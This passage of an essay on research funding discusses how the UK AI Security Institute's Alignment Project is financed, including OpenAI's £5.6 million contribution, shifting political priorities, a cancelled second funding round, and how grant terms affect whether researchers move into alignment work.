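Company contributions also make it harder to calculate how much research public money adds. OpenAI might have given the £5.6 million to independent researchers anyway, in which case AISI only changed who received it. But if OpenAI gave the money because AISI had experts who could choose good projects, the government's spending brought in private money for the field.

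### Changing political priorities

Ministers can lose interest in alignment or redirect the money toward economic growth or defence, which AI Forge already serves. But a change of emphasis doesn't always end the research. AISI launched the Alignment Project about five months after the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name.

The cancelled second round is more worrying. When UK AISI updated its website in March 2026, it still expected to reopen applications in the summer, but by mid-August it had dropped that plan. The reason may not have been political, since the alignment team had left to found Resolution in the meantime, but the effect on researchers is the same.

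Unreliable funding also encourages scientists to relabel their existing work. If changing subject is as costly as Myers found, a scientist who expects the money to stop after a year has good reason to continue the old research under a new title. The scientists most willing to switch would then lose the most when a program ends.

Private funding can be just as unreliable, since a company or philanthropist can change priorities without asking anyone. The Alignment Project has some protection because its backers include three national governments as well as companies and charities, so the others could continue if one left. Its payment terms offer less protection, because AISI usually pays monthly for work already done and ends the agreement if the lead researcher moves to another university. A five-year grant that moved with the researcher would be harder for a new minister to redirect, and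 would give a mathematician a better reason to move permanently into alignment research.
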